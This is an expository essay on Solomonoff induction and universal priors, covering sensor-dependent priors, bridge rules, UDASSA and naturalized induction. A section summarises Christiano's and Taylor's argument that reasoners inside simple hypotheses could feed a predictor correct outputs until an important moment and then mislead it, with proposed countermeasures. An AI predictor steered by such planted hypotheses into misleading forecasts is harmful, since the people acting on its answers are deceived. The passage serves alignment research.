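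Lindley objected to priors over the real quantity that vary with the experiment. A channel-induced prior changes with the sensor, but it is a prior over observations, so his objection doesn't apply as long as the prior over worlds stays fixed. If the two laboratories share a uniform prior for θ, they should still make different predictions about their experiments. The first should assign probability 1/13 to exactly three successes, and the second should assign probability 1/52 to stopping at trial 12. These probabilities differ only because the experiments differ.

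Part of the objection does carry over to agents that apply $M$ directly to their own streams. Before examining any emeralds, the colour robot favours "always green" and the grue robot favours "always grue". The robots differ only in the sensor each is about to use, so their initial opinions about the emeralds depend on how they will study them. Statisticians who follow Jeffreys end up in this position because they change their prior over θ when the experiment changes, whereas the robots do so because they keep the same prior over streams when the meaning of the symbols changes.

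The consequences are also worse for the robots, because no evidence from before $t$ reduces their disagreement. The laboratories' two priors differ by a smooth factor of $1/\sqrt{\theta}$, whose effect shrinks as evidence about θ accumulates.

A defender of $M$ could borrow Bernardo's reply and treat $M$ as a standard for measuring how well a stream can be predicted, not as a description of what an agent should believe about the world. The log-loss guarantee supports this interpretation. Jeffreys priors have a similar justification: Kass and Wasserman cite a proof by Clarke and Barron that, in the long run, the Jeffreys prior minimizes the worst-case expected excess log loss relative to a forecaster who knows θ. But Bernardo's scientists also have their own priors to use when making decisions, while AIXI has only the universal prior and uses it to choose its actions.

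## The case for fitting the prior to the agent

An agent that must act on a single prior has reason to put everything it knows into that prior. A designer knows how a robot's camera works before the robot records its first image, and the robot could also know that it is a robot with a camera. $M$ reflects neither fact, and each is an argument for fitting the prior to the agent.

### Building knowledge into the machine

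In *Algorithmic Probability*, Solomonoff (2009) writes that he long considered the prior's dependence on a universal machine a serious flaw. He later came to see the choice of machine as the way to include what a statistician knows before seeing the data. He argues that one can make predictions without data but not without prior information, and that using the same machine for every problem would leave no way to include that information.

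Suppose a program that decodes a camera's image format takes 5,000 bits. A designer can add it to the machine's language as a command with a 10-bit name. Every hypothesis that uses the decoder then becomes 4,990 bits shorter, and its weight rises by a factor of $2^{4990}$ relative to hypotheses that don't use it. This advantage doesn't grow with the number of images, so it matters most when data are scarce. Solomonoff likewise warns that differences between machines can change the results considerably for small samples.

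Solomonoff compares two physicians. One diagnoses patients using medical training and years of personal experience, while the other tries to be objective and relies only on textbooks. A lawyer might prefer to defend the second physician's decisions in court, but a patient would do better with the first.

The example shows that a physician should use all the available evidence, but not that the evidence has to be in the prior. The first physician's experience consists of past observations, and the second could read the same case files. In Solomonoff's own account of a scientist's life, the scientist is born with just enough prior knowledge to learn to walk and communicate, and everything learned later becomes prior knowledge for the next problem. An agent that starts with $M$ and remembers its whole history automatically carries over what it learns in the same way. The argument for changing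 the prior is therefore strongest for what an agent needs at birth, which may well include knowledge of its sensors.

In *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation*, Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov argue that an unbiased agent could need so much experience that it fails to secure its own survival, even with unlimited computing power. They therefore want an agent that is "universal, but biased towards our world", and they propose introducing this bias through the choice of machine.

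They also describe a kind of built-in knowledge that can differ from sensor to sensor. A *representation* is a program $S$ that turns short descriptions into data of a particular kind, such as images. For a series of images $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_n$ and a good choice of $S$,

$$K(\alpha_1\alpha_2\dots\alpha_n) \approx \ell(S) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} K(\alpha_i \mid S),$$

where $K(\alpha_i \mid S)$ is the length of the shortest description of an image for a machine that already has $S$. Suppose $S$ takes a million bits and each image then takes 100,000. A hundred images cost 11 million bits together, but would cost up to 110 million if each description had to include $S$ again.

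$M$ uses the whole history at once, so it can learn $S$ from the images, and the bits needed to specify $S$ count against it only once. Building $S$ in would save it at most about a million bits. A practical program gains much more because it has to search for its hypotheses. Finding ten 20-bit models jointly means searching $2^{200}$ combinations, but if $S$ lets the program search for each model separately, there are only $10 \times 2^{20}$, or about ten million, candidates to try.

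### Supplying the same knowledge as data

A designer can also leave $M$ unchanged and give the robot a description of its sensor before its first observation. Rathmanner and Hutter describe two ways to add background knowledge, which they call nearly equivalent in theory: placing it before the new data, or measuring complexity relative to it. They recommend the first for past observations and the second for partial hypotheses. A sensor description is a partial hypothesis, but placing it before the data makes the comparison with the channel-induced prior $M_h$ easier to follow.

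Let $y$ be a program for the channel $h$, written in a code that marks its own end. After reading $y$, the robot gives an observation stream $x$ the probability

$$M(x \mid y) = \frac{M(yx)}{M(y)}.$$

One way to produce $yx$ is to print $y$, run the universal machine on fresh coin flips to get a world history, and pass the history through the channel that $y$ describes. The instructions after the printing step are the same for every sensor, so for some constant $a$,

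$$M(yx) \ge 2^{-(K(y)+a)}\,M_h(x).$$

The denominator can't be much larger than $2^{-K(y)}$. No complete description in this code is the beginning of another, so their probabilities sum to at most one, and a standard coding theorem then gives $M(y) \le 2^{-K(y)+b}$ for some constant $b$. Dividing the two inequalities gives

$$M(x \mid y) \ge 2^{-(a+b)}\,M_h(x).$$

The length of the sensor's description has cancelled out. A robot that ignores a camera with a million-bit description may lose about a million bits, by the $K(h)$ bound derived earlier. If it reads the description first, it loses at most $a+b$ bits compared with a robot whose prior has the camera built in, and $a+b$ is the same for every camera.

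A wrong description also does limited harm. Another program prints $y$, ignores it and runs the universal machine. By the same calculation, $M(x \mid y)$ is at least a fixed fraction of $M(x)$, whatever $y$ contains. A robot with a false manual therefore loses at most a constant number of bits compared with a robot that has no manual. The loss can be infinite if the wrong channel is built into the robot's prior.

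If the channel has a computable right inverse, the bound also holds in the other direction, with a constant that depends on the sensor, so $M_h$ and $M(\cdot \mid y)$ agree up to a constant factor. This fails for the sensor that sends every bit twice, because $M_h$ gives a mismatched pair probability zero, while $M$ gives it positive probability under any manual.

### What a description cannot settle

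A constant number of bits is still enough to decide a single prediction. Take the grue robot just before its sensor switches, when it has received 982,093 zeros from green emeralds. It can predict the next emerald in three ways:

| Prior | Probability that the next emerald is green |
|---|---|
| $M$ without a description | About $2^{-29}$ |
| $M$ after reading a description of the sensor | Depends on a few bits of instructions |
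| $M_h$, with the sensor built in | About $1 - 2^{-29}$ |

Under $M_h$, the world in which every emerald is green is very simple, and the robot knows that its sensor will report the next green emerald as a 1. It therefore agrees with the colour robot that the next emerald will be green, although the two use different priors over observations.

The robot that has only read the description must compare two short programs. One ignores the description and prints zeros forever. The other generates a world of green emeralds and applies the description to it. If the second program is five bits longer, and these are the only two that matter, the probability of a green emerald is 1/33. Examining more emeralds before the switch would not change this, because both programs predict only zeros until then.

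Both $M_h$ and $M(\cdot \mid y)$ come from conditioning, but on different facts. Conditioning on the random program *beginning* with the code for "generate a world, then apply $h$" gives exactly $M_h$. Conditioning on a description of $h$ *appearing in the data* makes programs that use the description shorter, but programs that ignore it remain possible. An agent can't learn from its observations how the program behind them begins, so conditioning on data can't commit the agent to interpreting the stream through the sensor.

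Potapov and Rodionov's representations are commitments of this kind, because $S$ is the first part of every program the agent considers. They point out that for any two universal machines $U$ and $V$, any representation $S$ for $U$ has an equivalent for $V$, which consists of the code that makes $V$ imitate $U$, followed by $S$. A designer can therefore get the effect of a different machine by fixing how programs begin, but not just by showing the agent a text.

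More background data can reduce the difference. Suppose the grue robot also has records from ten other devices, each with a description that correctly predicted a switch at some arbitrary time. A program that ignores the descriptions needs roughly 29 bits for each switch, or 290 bits for all ten, which far outweighs its five-bit advantage. The robot has learned to trust descriptions, even about a switch that no device like it has reached yet. It still can't rule out that its own description is wrong, but a hypothesis that makes this one exception needs extra instructions.

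### Predictors trained on text and tested on sound

Experiments with trained predictors give some idea of how much worse predictions are when the prior comes from the wrong kind of data. A predictor can be used to compress files, and the length of the compressed file is almost exactly the predictor's log loss. In *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, Long, Novack and Donahue (2026) used Llama 2, a text-trained language model with 7 billion parameters, to predict recordings whose bytes they had converted into text characters. They tested it on 1,000 random excerpts from each collection of recordings, with 1,024 samples per excerpt. On 16-bit recordings of people reading English aloud, Llama 2 reduced the data by a factor of 1.64. FLAC, a standard audio compressor, achieved 1.74, and a model with only 90 million parameters that had trained on such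 recordings achieved 2.11. On 8-bit piano music, the three factors were 1.33, 1.69 and 7.94. Llama 2 beat FLAC in only one of the twelve main comparisons, on 8-bit recordings of spoken digits, and never beat the model trained on sound.

Each excerpt of read speech lasted about 0.06 seconds, so Llama 2 had little time to adapt and its prior mattered a lot. Its loss was about 2.2 bits per audio sample higher than that of the model trained on sound. This supports Solomonoff's point about small samples, although Llama 2 dates from 2023 and newer models might do better.

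In the same study, one model trained on all the sound collections together reached 2.10 on read speech, almost the same as the specialist. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained small models on 165 gigabytes of text, images, sound or mixtures of these, and tested them on a gigabyte of each. Models generally did poorly on kinds of data they had not trained on, but a model trained on all three did nearly as well on each as the specialists. One predictor can therefore serve several sensors with little loss in performance if its background includes data from each of them.

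$M$ has no such background, since it starts from random programs. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) tested a practical version of this by training models on the output of random computations before training them on real data. The models then learned real-world data faster and generalized better. A starting point that is not fitted to any sensor can therefore be useful, though the experiment did not compare it with one fitted to the right sensor.

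### Knowing which predictor receives the string

Besides its stream and its sensor, an agent that uses $M$ knows that somebody is using $M$ to predict this stream, and perhaps that important decisions depend on the result. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that ignoring this knowledge could badly distort the predictions. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, a post by the researcher Jessica Taylor, develops the argument with an example. In the example, people give a predictor a series of bits from a sensor and ask it what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year, intending to act on the answer.

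Some of the programs behind $M$ compute the history of an entire world and then output part of it. Such a program needs a bridge rule, which specifies which features of the modelled world become the agent's observations. The correct hypothesis models the world that contains the agent's sensor, and its bridge rule locates the sensor there. The rule may be long, because the laws of physics don't single out one sensor among the objects in the universe.

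Another simple world might contain intelligent beings who suspect that an agent elsewhere is using $M$. They could work out which strings the agent is likely to give it, and write those strings where a short bridge rule might read them. The program for their world would then reproduce the agent's observations so far, but the beings would choose what comes next. If they wanted to influence the agent's decisions, they could make correct predictions until an important moment and then give a misleading one.

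Some invented numbers show how this hypothesis could get more weight than the correct one:

| Bits needed for | Correct hypothesis | World with reasoners |
|---|---|---|
| The laws of the world | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The bridge rule | 400 | 100 |
| Picking this string from the likely inputs | None | 200 |
| Total | 1,400 | 1,300 |

$M$ would favour the world with reasoners by a factor of $2^{100}$. The reasoners save bits because they consider only strings that somebody might plausibly give to a predictor that uses $M$. Taylor calls this an *anthropic update*, a change in belief that accounts for one's own situation as an observer. Reasoners inside a hypothesis can make this update, but plain Solomonoff induction can't, because the fact that $M$ is receiving the string is not part of the string. If the agent could make the same update, the correct hypothesis might need only 200 bits to pick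 out the agent's sensor, which would reduce the hypothesis's total to 1,200 bits and make it the favourite.

The log loss guarantee limits the total log loss from misleading answers to about 1,400 bits, the length of the correct hypothesis, so these answers can't continue forever. But the reasoners would choose to mislead on the prediction that mattered most.

One objection is that the reasoners can't observe the bridge rule that reads their world. If they don't know where the output comes from, their efforts to control it seem no better than guesses. Christiano replies that they could write the same string in many places at once and ignore the bridge rules they can't influence. Nobody can calculate the totals in the table for real worlds, so it remains uncertain whether such hypotheses would dominate. But the argument's narrower point, that the agent has relevant knowledge which $M$ leaves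 out, doesn't depend on whether they would.

### Conditioning on the agent's situation

Taylor considers a predictor that makes the anthropic update by treating itself as one of the physical predictors in the world. A comment on the post suggests approximating this by having the agent's own source code add very little to the complexity of a hypothesis. A bridge rule could then pick out the place where this code is running without adding much complexity. The designer could also supply a model of physics, or even the bridge rules themselves, and have them count for similarly little. This resembles giving the robot a description of its sensor, except that the description covers the whole agent.

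The update could create a new problem. Suppose a distant civilization builds 999 copies of the predictor, gives them the same observations as the original, and then sends every copy the same message, which the civilization has chosen. A predictor that assigned equal probability to being any of the 1,000 would expect that message with probability 99.9%. Excluding simulated copies might not solve the problem because, as Taylor points out, the civilization could use real planets instead.

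The comment's reply is that this expectation may be perfectly rational. Somebody with good reason to think such copies exist should take seriously the possibility of being one. If the original has far more influence over the future than the copies, an agent with the right goals will act as if it were the original, whatever it believes. By the comment's own account, this only moves the difficulty to the agent's goals, because the agent may have to learn them by predicting a human teacher, and the copies' builders could distort those predictions too.

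Taylor also considers giving more weight to predictors whose decisions have more influence. This would require knowing in advance which parts of the universe matter, and any mistake could be exploited, for example by giving the copies control over a region wrongly treated as important. Taylor and Christiano were both pessimistic about getting this right before having a working method of induction.

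Another idea is to penalize hypotheses that need a lot of computation, such as those that simulate a civilization. Taylor doubts that this would be enough, because a program could use abstract reasoning to predict what such a civilization would do without simulating it in detail. A reader of the post asks how the program could predict what the civilization would write without simulating it, and the discussion doesn't resolve this.

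### Separate priors for physics and bridge rules

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, has suggested changing how a prior treats bridge rules. The laws of physics may have a short description but require enormous amounts of computation. A bridge rule may be the opposite, easy to compute but long to describe, because sensors are irregular objects. Kosoy therefore proposes to draw the two parts of a hypothesis from different priors:

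1. Draw a world history from the universal prior.
2. Draw a whole number $n$ from a distribution that often gives very large values.
3. Build a finite automaton, a simple machine with $n$ internal states, and fill in its table of transitions at random.
4. Run the world history through the automaton to get the observations.

This is a channel-induced prior with a random channel. For a fixed $n$, every table of that size is equally likely, so an irregular table is as likely as one with a short description. Kosoy argues that, under this prior, worlds with reasoners would lose the advantage they gain by shortening the bridge rule.

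Kosoy acknowledges that the new prior differs from $M$ by at most a constant factor. But the advantage it is meant to remove, such as the $2^{100}$ in the example above, is also a constant factor.

Christiano objected that a hypothesis might describe a giant world in which every possible computation takes place and leave the bridge rule to select the right one. Kosoy replied that such a hypothesis would have a very low prior probability. To select a program of $k$ bits, the automaton would need at least on the order of $k$ states arranged in a particular way. In a random automaton with $m$ states, that arrangement occurs with probability of roughly $m^{-k}$. For $k = 100$ and $m = 1{,}000{,}000$, this is about $2^{-1993}$, compared with $2^{-100}$ for describing the program directly. Christiano still worried that the prior could be wrong in other ways, such as its choice of programming language,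 and that reasoners could exploit any gap. Kosoy thought that many such errors would affect correct and misleading hypotheses alike.

Kosoy also expects a theorem that agents in the same universe with roughly the same information will reach similar conclusions under this prior, as the typical size of the automaton grows. That would come close to *same world*, in which agents with equivalent evidence agree. But the theorem could not cover every pair of sensors. All agents still apply the same function to their own streams, so the colour and grue robots would still disagree. "Roughly the same information" would have to exclude them, perhaps by requiring that a small automaton can convert one stream into the other. Two states are enough to convert between the camera and microphone streams in the dark room, but an automaton converting between the colour and grue streams would need more than 982,000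 states, because it would have to count 982,093 emeralds.

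## Priors over worlds, with a rule for reading off observations

Kosoy's proposal draws the world and the bridge rule separately. The same division works with ordinary description lengths. Let $w$ be a world, meaning a program that writes a world history, and let $b$ be a program for an agent's bridge rule. The hypothesis that this world exists and that the agent reads it in this way gets the weight

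$$2^{-(K(w)+K(b\mid w))}.$$

The first term is the same for every agent that uses the same universal machine. The second, $K(b \mid w)$, can differ between agents. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs the bridge rule when given the shortest program for the world. In the dark room, both robots can use the same world, but the camera's bridge rule copies the lamp's state and the microphone's rule marks each change in that state.

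### What the split adds to M

$M$ already contains these two-part hypotheses. Let $T$ be a machine that reads a program for a world $w$, then a program for a bridge rule $b$, and runs the second on the output of the first. $U$ can simulate $T$ after reading a prefix of some length $c$. A pair $(w, b)$ that produces the stream $x$ without coin flips therefore adds at least $2^{-(c+K(w)+K(b\mid w))}$ to $M(x)$.

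Conversely, feeding $T$ with random bits gives a universal prior. One of $T$'s world programs runs $U$ on fresh coin flips, and one of its bridge rules copies whatever it reads. Both have a fixed length, so $T$ gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that $M$ gives it. Splitting each hypothesis into a world program and a bridge rule therefore changes the probability of a stream by at most a constant factor, and the log loss guarantee still holds.

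The gain is that the agent now has a probability for the lamp. After observing $x$, it gives each world a weight of

$$2^{-K(w)} \sum_{b} 2^{-K(b\mid w)},$$

where the sum runs over the bridge rules that turn $w$ into a stream beginning with $x$. It can then add up the weights of the worlds in which the lamp is on a minute from now. An agent that uses $M$ alone needs somebody to supply a rule that connects its stream to the room, whereas this agent infers the rule along with the world.

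The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that the shortest program for an agent's observations must have two separate parts. The code for the world and the code for reading it might be interwoven, or the world's program might also serve as the observer's coordinates. The conditional term $K(b\mid w)$ covers such cases, because the bridge rule can reuse anything in the world's program. By a standard theorem, the shortest program for a world and a bridge rule together has length $K(w)+K(b\mid w)$, within a constant. But the theorem doesn't show that the shortest program for a real agent's stream simulates a world.

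### Simple physics or a simple bridge

Rob Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* uses a small example to show why an agent has to weigh the two parts together. An imaginary agent, Cai, sees colours in groups of four, such as cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta. Cai supposes that it is the middle tile of a three-by-three grid and that each group shows its southern, western, northern and eastern neighbours, with cyan standing for black, yellow for white and magenta for grey.

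Two hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen. In one, these correspondences always hold, but the laws of the grid need several exceptions about when tiles turn black or white. In the other, the grid has a single law, that adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades, but a grey tile to the north looks black to Cai. The first hypothesis has a simpler bridge but more complex physics than the second. They predict different colours from now on, so the choice between them isn't a matter of taste.

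Ignoring the complexity of either the world or the bridge rule leads to absurd conclusions. If the complexity of bridge rules doesn't count, the universe could be a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each of its atoms to some complex experience. If only the simplest bridge rules are allowed, the world must consist of objects shaped just like the agent's experiences. $M$ includes hypotheses of both kinds but penalizes each for its full length.

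An agent needs a bridge rule because its model of the world and its sense data are of different types. The model might describe atoms or quantum fields, while the data arrive in some internal format such as "red" and "green". Using the word "red" in both places would only hide the difference. Bensinger objects to hard-coding the bridge rule, which would save the agent from having to infer it, because designers aren't infinitely confident about how the agent's perceptions arise from physics, and the hardware may change. This fits the earlier result that an agent with false certainty about a channel can lose any number of bits.

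The history of astronomy contains the same trade-off. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, compares the geocentric and heliocentric models on the astronomical tables available in 1600. The heliocentric model $q^H$ has simpler motions, but its observer program $s^H$ must convert positions relative to the Sun into positions seen from Earth. If both models fitted the tables perfectly, the heliocentric one would be better exactly when

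$$\ell(q^G) - \ell(q^H) > \ell(s^H) - \ell(s^G),$$

that is, when the simplification of the planets' motions saves more bits than the change of coordinates costs. If a model gets some of the tables wrong, the bits needed to correct it count against it too.

### Finding the observer in a theory of everything

Hutter is mainly concerned about theories that explain too much. Writing the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on one after another produces a string that contains every finite string. If a finite string can record our universe, this string contains a perfect record of it, and a very short program prints the whole string. Hutter calls this a theory of nothing rather than a theory of everything, because finding the record requires a number as long as the record itself.

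The remedy is to add the length of an observer program $s$, which extracts an observer's data from the universe that a program $q$ generates. Hutter's example of an observer is a video camera, fixed to the Earth or mounted on a robot. Hutter selects the pair $(q,s)$ with the smallest $\ell(q)+\ell(s)$ among those that reproduce the observations so far. If the universe or the observation process is random, Hutter adds the pair's log loss on those observations to the total.

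Locating an observer in a large universe can take surprisingly few bits. Hutter estimates that about $3 \times 10^{22}$ stars have ever existed, so picking out the Sun from a list ordered by date of creation takes about 75 bits. Picking out Earth from eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person from seven billion takes another 33, for a total of 111 bits. Hutter guesses that a program simulating known particle physics and gravity would take around 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, though the shortest might be a tenth as long. A theory that puts us in a random corner of a huge universe can therefore easily save more bits by having simpler laws than it needs to say where we are.

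These 111 bits cover only part of the bridge rule. They give positions in lists of stars, planets and people, but a program that starts from particles must first identify which particles make up a star or a person. The observer program must also specify where the camera points and how it turns light into bits.

Hutter suggests that the split separates objective knowledge, in $q$, from subjective knowledge, in $s$. But we can move the boundary between them. A short program can generate every computable universe by running every possible program. If we choose this multiverse as the world, the bridge rule has to contain $q$ to find our universe, and the total length grows by only a constant. Two agents might therefore expect the same events while dividing their hypotheses differently. To test whether they agree about the world, we should compare their probabilities for events such as the lamp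 being on, not the programs they call worlds.

Hutter also offers a proof that the simplest theory is the most likely to predict correctly, assuming our universe and our place in it are random draws. However, the proof simplifies by assuming that the observer sees the entire universe, so $s$ just copies its input. It therefore does not show how to weigh two bridge rules against each other.

### A camera and a microphone in two worlds

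Suppose that only two worlds, A and B, are compatible with everything a camera agent and a microphone agent have observed. World A takes 400 bits to describe and world B takes 410. The bridge rules have these lengths:

| | World | Camera rule | Camera total | Microphone rule | Microphone total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 300 | 700 | 250 | 650 |
| B | 410 | 285 | 695 | 250 | 660 |

The camera agent favours B by a factor of $2^5$, or 32, and gives it a probability of about 97%. The microphone agent favours A by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024, and gives it a probability of about 99.9%. If the lamp fails tomorrow in A and keeps working in B, the camera agent expects it to keep working and the microphone agent is almost certain it will fail. They use the same universal machine and the same prior over worlds, but they disagree because the camera is 15 bits easier to specify in B, which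 outweighs the 10 extra bits needed to specify B.

Perhaps the weights of the bridge rules should add up to one within each world, so that no world gains from having many short ones. Suppose they add up to ½ in A and ¼ in B. Normalizing them doubles every weight in A and quadruples every weight in B. The camera agent then favours B by a factor of $2^6$, and the microphone agent favours A by a factor of $2^9$. The ratio between their odds is still $2^{15}$, because normalizing multiplies both agents' odds by the same factor.

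A stricter version normalizes only over the rules that reproduce the agent's own stream so far. This removes the disagreement, since both agents now favour A by $2^{10}$, the ratio given by the worlds' own lengths. But it also prevents them from learning. A bridge rule can ignore the world and print a stream stored in its own code, so every world has some rule that fits any stream. After normalization, every world fits the data equally well, so the odds between A and B never change.

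The agents can agree and still learn if changing from A to B alters the length of every agent's bridge rule by the same amount. If the amounts differ, the relation between the agents' sensors limits how much they can disagree. Suppose a program of $c$ bits converts the microphone's stream into the camera's, and one of $d$ bits does the reverse. In any world, a rule for the microphone plus the first program gives a rule for the camera, so the camera's rule is at most about $c$ bits longer than the microphone's. By the same reasoning, the microphone's is at most about $d$ bits longer than the camera's. The agents' odds between any two worlds can therefore differ by a factor of at most about $2^{c+d}$.

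In the table, the camera's rule is 50 bits longer than the microphone's in A and 35 bits longer in B, and the 15-bit difference is the disagreement. The conversion from microphone to camera must therefore take at least about 50 bits. The conversion between lamp states and clicks is much simpler, so the robots in the dark room cannot disagree as much.

The agents could also exchange records and look for hypotheses that explain both streams. If neither bridge rule helps describe the other, A takes 400 + 300 + 250 = 950 bits and B takes 945, so both agents favour B by a factor of 32. But they would first have to agree on a format for the combined record, and from then on they would be using one stream instead of two.

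### The grue sensor again

After 982,093 green emeralds, the colour robot and the grue robot have received the same zeros. If they infer the bridge rule from a shared two-part prior, they therefore have the same beliefs about worlds and about their own sensors. If both have also been taught that their early zeros came from green emeralds, each robot's best hypothesis is that all emeralds are green and that its sensor always writes 0 for green. Both then expect the next emerald to be green, whereas the robots that used $M$ with fixed interpretations made opposite predictions. The grue robot now predicts the emerald's colour correctly, though it still predicts the wrong symbol.

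Then the grue robot receives a 1. Either emeralds examined from now on are blue, or they are still green and the sensor has swapped its symbols. Both explanations must specify when the change happened, so the 29 bits needed for that cancel out. If the first explanation needs 12 further bits of instructions and the second needs 10, the robot considers it four times as likely that the sensor has changed, and gives an 80% probability that later emeralds are green. If the lengths were reversed, the probability would be 20%. The colour robot, which has received another zero, remains almost certain that later emeralds are green.

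So the disagreement now arises after the switch instead of before it, and depends on a few bits instead of 29. More emeralds won't resolve it, because both explanations predict the same symbols forever. A second light detector that still reports green would help a little, because the blue-emerald hypothesis would also have to say that this detector swapped its symbols at the same moment. That lengthens the hypothesis by only a few more bits, because it already specifies the time.

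### Weighing observers as well as worlds

A defender of the camera agent could say that the two agents don't have equivalent evidence, since each knows which observer it is. UDASSA ("universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption") is an approach that treats this knowledge as evidence. *UDASSA*, a wiki page on the idea's history, credits the computer engineer Wei Dai with proposing it on a mailing list and suggests that Christiano reinvented it in 2011. In *UD + ASSA*, posted to the same list, Finney (2005) described the universal distribution as an account of what exists and the self-selection assumption as, roughly, an account of what we can know.

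UDASSA assigns probabilities to observer-moments, which are stretches of experience too short to contain any perceptible change. Each observer-moment's weight is the probability that the universal distribution gives to a description of it. Under UDASSA, you reason as if your present experience were drawn at random from all observer-moments according to these weights. *Summary of UDASSA* conjectures that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe in which observers evolve and one that selects an observer from it. Each part can be short compared with a program that stores all the details of one observer directly.

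If we treat the agents in the table as observers, there are four possibilities, with weights $2^{-650}$ for the microphone agent in A, $2^{-660}$ for the microphone agent in B, $2^{-695}$ for the camera agent in B and $2^{-700}$ for the camera agent in A. An agent that didn't know which sensor it had would be nearly certain that it was the microphone agent in A. If it then learned that it had a camera, it would rule out both microphone possibilities and favour B by 32 to 1. Both agents have correctly updated the same prior over worlds and observers. They will still disagree about the world after sharing everything they have seen, because each has conditioned on having its own sensor, and the other can't do the same.

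UDASSA inherits a form of dominance. King and Ravid explain in *UDASSA* that the complexity of any other rule for sampling observers limits UDASSA's disadvantage relative to that rule. UDASSA can also handle a world with infinitely many observers. The observers can't all have the same positive probability, but weights that shrink as descriptions get longer can have a finite sum.

In the thread *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (2007), Dai said the approach was flawed but might lead to a more general account of rationality. One worry in the thread was that an AI built on it could never believe in a process that no program can compute, whatever the AI observed. Dai later abandoned UDASSA for updateless decision theory, in which an agent evaluates whole policies for acting instead of updating its beliefs about who it is.

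### Which bridge rules are short?

Carlsmith objects that UDASSA can give identical people very different weights for reasons that seem irrelevant. Suppose a person wakes once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking. If the shortest rule for finding an observer uses the room number in binary, room 2 needs one more digit than room 1. On a machine where each extra symbol divides the weight by three, UDASSA implies that the person should be 75% confident of being in room 1.

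They should then accept a bet that pays $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2, since its expected value is $5. But they accept it on both wakings, so they lose $40 in total every time. Defenders might answer that real bridge rules won't use room numbers. Carlsmith grants this, but thinks that whatever property the rules do use will probably favour some people just as strongly, with no better justification.

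Also, nobody knows what that property is. Carlsmith imagines ten identical people in a row of rooms. The room numbers are primes that increase from left to right, and the people's hats get larger from right to left. The person at one end might be easiest to specify by room number, and the person at the other end by hat size. UDASSA's advice is unknown until someone finds the shortest rule.

Christiano's argument about thick wires illustrates the danger of guessing. Suppose a computer with wires two atoms thick runs a simulation of a person, and somebody splits it into two working computers with wires one atom thick. Christiano argued that the total weight of the person's experience stays the same, because each layer offers one way to point to that experience both before the split and after it, when each layer is a separate computer. So a simulated person on thick wires has twice the weight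 of one on thin wires. A simulated person should therefore be willing to pay for thicker wires, even though they could not notice the change.

Carlsmith replies that this assumes a rule that searches among atoms. If it takes 20 bits to point to a layer of atoms, the total weight is $2 \times 2^{-20}$ both before and after the split. A rule might instead search among computers. If it takes 8 bits to point to a computer, the thick computer has weight $2^{-8}$ and the two thin ones have $2 \times 2^{-8}$ between them, so splitting the computer doubles the total. Christiano's conclusion depends on which kind of rule is shorter on the chosen universal machine, and the argument doesn't establish that.

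Carlsmith also asks why a short rule would pick out an observer. A rule written in the language of physics could more easily return the history of a quark. To return what a person sees, the rule must define "person" and "seeing", and those definitions may be long. Hutter's 111 bits do not include their length.

One response is to admit ignorance and treat yourself as equally likely to be any of the ten people in the row. Carlsmith considers this a natural default within one world, but it gives no way to compare worlds. Suppose a coin toss creates ten people on heads and ninety on tails, and you find yourself among them. Some rules weight each world by the number of people in it, which makes tails nine times as likely as heads. Others divide probability between the worlds first and then among the people in each, which leaves the odds even. The camera agent's choice between A and B is also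 a comparison of worlds, so this default can't settle it.

Defenders can also say that we don't have to be able to calculate an ideal standard, since full Bayesian reasoning is rarely feasible either. Carlsmith thinks the cases differ, because a quick Bayesian estimate is a simplified version of the full calculation, whereas a guess about the shortest bridge rule doesn't resemble the search for one.

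This problem is less serious for agents that only want to predict their own streams, because they can test bridge rules against the data, and a rule that predicts badly loses weight. But the camera and microphone agents disagree about two worlds that both fit the data, so the conclusion depends entirely on the rule lengths, 300 and 285 bits. Writing out a 285-bit rule would prove that specifying the camera in B takes at most 285 bits. Showing that this favours B would also require proving that A has no comparably short rule, which no algorithm can do in general.

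### Inputs that are not symbols

A bridge rule has to output observations in a definite format. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Wei Dai asks how the theory is supposed to apply to people, whose perceptions are experiences, such as the look of red, rather than strings of symbols.

One commenter replied that the nature of experience is irrelevant because bits can represent any input. Another objected that if our minds use analogue computation, a string of bits may only approximate our reasoning. The first commenter answered that digital systems can approximate analogue ones as closely as we like. Someone else pointed out that the brain represents perceptions. Hutter similarly suggests that signals in the optic and other sensory nerves could serve as a person's stream.

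These replies make it plausible that a suitable string exists, but many strings would be suitable. A person's stream could be the activity of the retina, the signals in the optic nerve or some later pattern in the visual cortex, and each of these could be written in bits in countless ways. For someone with a two-part prior, each choice requires a different bridge rule. By the bound on conversions, switching from one choice to another can shift the odds between worlds by up to about $c+d$ bits, where $c$ and $d$ are the lengths of the programs that convert each format into the other. If one format loses information that the other keeps, one of those programs doesn't exist, so the bound doesn't apply.

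Bensinger adds that an agent's evidence can also come from inside the agent. A program that can sense how much memory it is using learns that the world contains a copy of it with at least that much memory. A bridge rule for such an agent must extract the state of the agent's hardware from the modelled world.

### A world that contains the agent

The two-part prior does not require the modelled world to contain the agent's hardware. A bridge rule could read the state of the lamp from a room that contains no robot, and the hypothesis would fit the robot's observations just as well. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) uses the term *naturalized induction* for the harder task of inferring a universe that contains and computes the agent.

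One of the three open questions Soares identifies is which environments the agent should consider. Almost no Turing machines contain a given algorithm, so it would be natural to keep only those that do, but it is hard to define what it means for a machine to contain an algorithm. The set of environments must also include the real world, even if present-day physics turns out to be wrong.

Another question is how to score the agent's predictions. In a realistic world, the agent could build new sensors or make its surroundings easier to predict, and it isn't obvious whether either should improve its score. The remaining question is how to define a preference for simplicity over this set of possible realities.

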